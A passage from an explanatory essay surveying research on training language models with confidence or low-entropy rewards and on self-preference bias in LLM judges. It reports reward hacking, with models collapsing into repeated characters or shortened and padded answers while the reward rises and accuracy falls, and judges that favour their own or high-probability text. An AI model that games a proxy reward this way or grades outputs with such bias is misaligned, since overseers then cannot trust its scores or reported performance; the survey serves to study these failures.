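Rewarding a model for confidence can improve its accuracy if it tends to be more confident when it is right. *Maximizing Confidence Alone* reports gains across models of several sizes, including Qwen2.5, on school and competition mathematics and on difficult science questions. Some of the largest gains came from mathematics models that had scored near zero because they didn't follow the instructions, so they probably learned partly how to present an answer. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025)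 groups answers by meaning and rewards low entropy across the groups, so the model can vary its wording. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) claims results comparable to or better than those of large-scale supervised reinforcement learning after a few training steps on one unlabelled question.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a small Qwen2.5 model, trained on mathematics with a reward for low entropy, soon repeated the same character whatever the question. An endlessly repeated character has almost no entropy, which makes it the text equivalent of a dark room. The paper's own reward, which measures how far each prediction is from giving all tokens equal probability, avoided this collapse in the paper's experiments.

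### When the gains reverse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards of this kind. One is majority voting, where the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. They show that if training fully optimised this reward in each round, with a KL penalty of strength β, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β equal to 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training raises the probability more slowly, but it does so whether or not the answer is correct.

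One study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition questions. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The study varied the batch size, the KL penalty and other settings, but nearly every version eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

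| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority voting, or distance from a uniform prediction | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Average surprise or entropy per token | Text became repetitive |

As with the robot's log, scoring by the total favours writing less, and scoring by the average favours padding with predictable material.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured, and in the other three its answer changed between right and wrong. Training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still led the model to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. This could happen if training makes a model more decisive in general, which helps wherever the answer it already favours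 is right.

Wrong majority answers seem to cause much of the decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that accuracy stabilised when researchers removed the questions on which the majority was wrong. Identifying those questions requires the correct answers, so this method can't be used without labels.

The number of problems also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but went wrong with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, suggests that this is because some of a network's parameters affect mainly one problem, while others push all answers the same way, for example towards a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters get signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow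 before the individual answers settle.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began abruptly once the number of problems passed a critical value. In a small network built like a language model, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, forecasts made from the network's initial state were right no more often than predicting collapse every time. A bonus for varied answers across problems stopped one shared bias, but another took its place and accuracy still suffered.

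Ding also mentions that other researchers found that random or spurious rewards can help some base models. An early gain is therefore weak evidence that the confidence reward gave the model useful information. The later decline is harder to dismiss, because the reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

These experiments come closest to testing how a current kind of system behaves when rewarded for its own low surprise. The models learned to make their text more predictable, and some went to extremes that resemble the dark room. But the reward built in that preference and the questions were fixed, so the experiments don't show whether such a model would steer a conversation towards easier subjects. Where systems set their own questions, designers may reward uncertainty instead. In R-Zero, which He and colleagues describe, a model gets the highest reward for inventing problems that leave another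 model about 50% confident.

### Judges that favour high-probability text

Developers often use language models to grade model outputs, and these judges tend to favour their own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models, found a strong bias in GPT-4, and proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise per token, so low perplexity means the judge assigns the text a high probability.

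Low-perplexity text might also be better written, so the study compared the judges' ratings with human ones. The judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on the judge recognising its own work. The comparison controls for quality only as far as the human ratings capture it, so if people overlooked some merit in the low-perplexity text, the judges would look biased when they weren't.

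Later work suggests that perplexity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divided the outputs seen by nine judges into four groups by perplexity. If familiarity were the whole cause, a judge would not favour its own outputs over others of similar perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio measuring self-preference was still 1.48 on programming tasks, where 1 means no bias. On health questions it was 1.03, so perplexity could account for nearly all of the bias there. The higher groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

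The same study asked each judge whether it had written each output. On programming tasks, self-preference was stronger for the outputs that judges recognised, with a ratio of 1.88. This doesn't fully separate recognition from familiarity, because a judge might recognise its own text by its high probability, and outputs within one perplexity group can still differ. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) considers two further influences, response style and the data used in later training.

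*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge still favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

None of these measurements separates familiar text from predictable text, because perplexity combines the two. A judge might give a high score to a bland, formulaic answer because it is predictable, or to a lively one because it resembles the judge's training data. Researchers could test this with pairs of answers that have the same content and quality but differ in either familiarity or predictability. They would need an estimate of entropy that doesn't come from the judge, which is as hard to get for text as it was for images.

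Here the familiar thing is an observation, the text that the judge reads, and no one is known to have rewarded the judge for preferring it. Pre-training teaches a model which text is probable, but not to rate that text highly. The preference may come from the training data, if well-regarded writing also tends to be more predictable, or from later training on human ratings. The studies don't trace it to either. Like the people who rated Zajonc's made-up words, the judges don't choose what to read next, so their scores are evidence of biased evaluation, not of a tendency to seek out familiar text.
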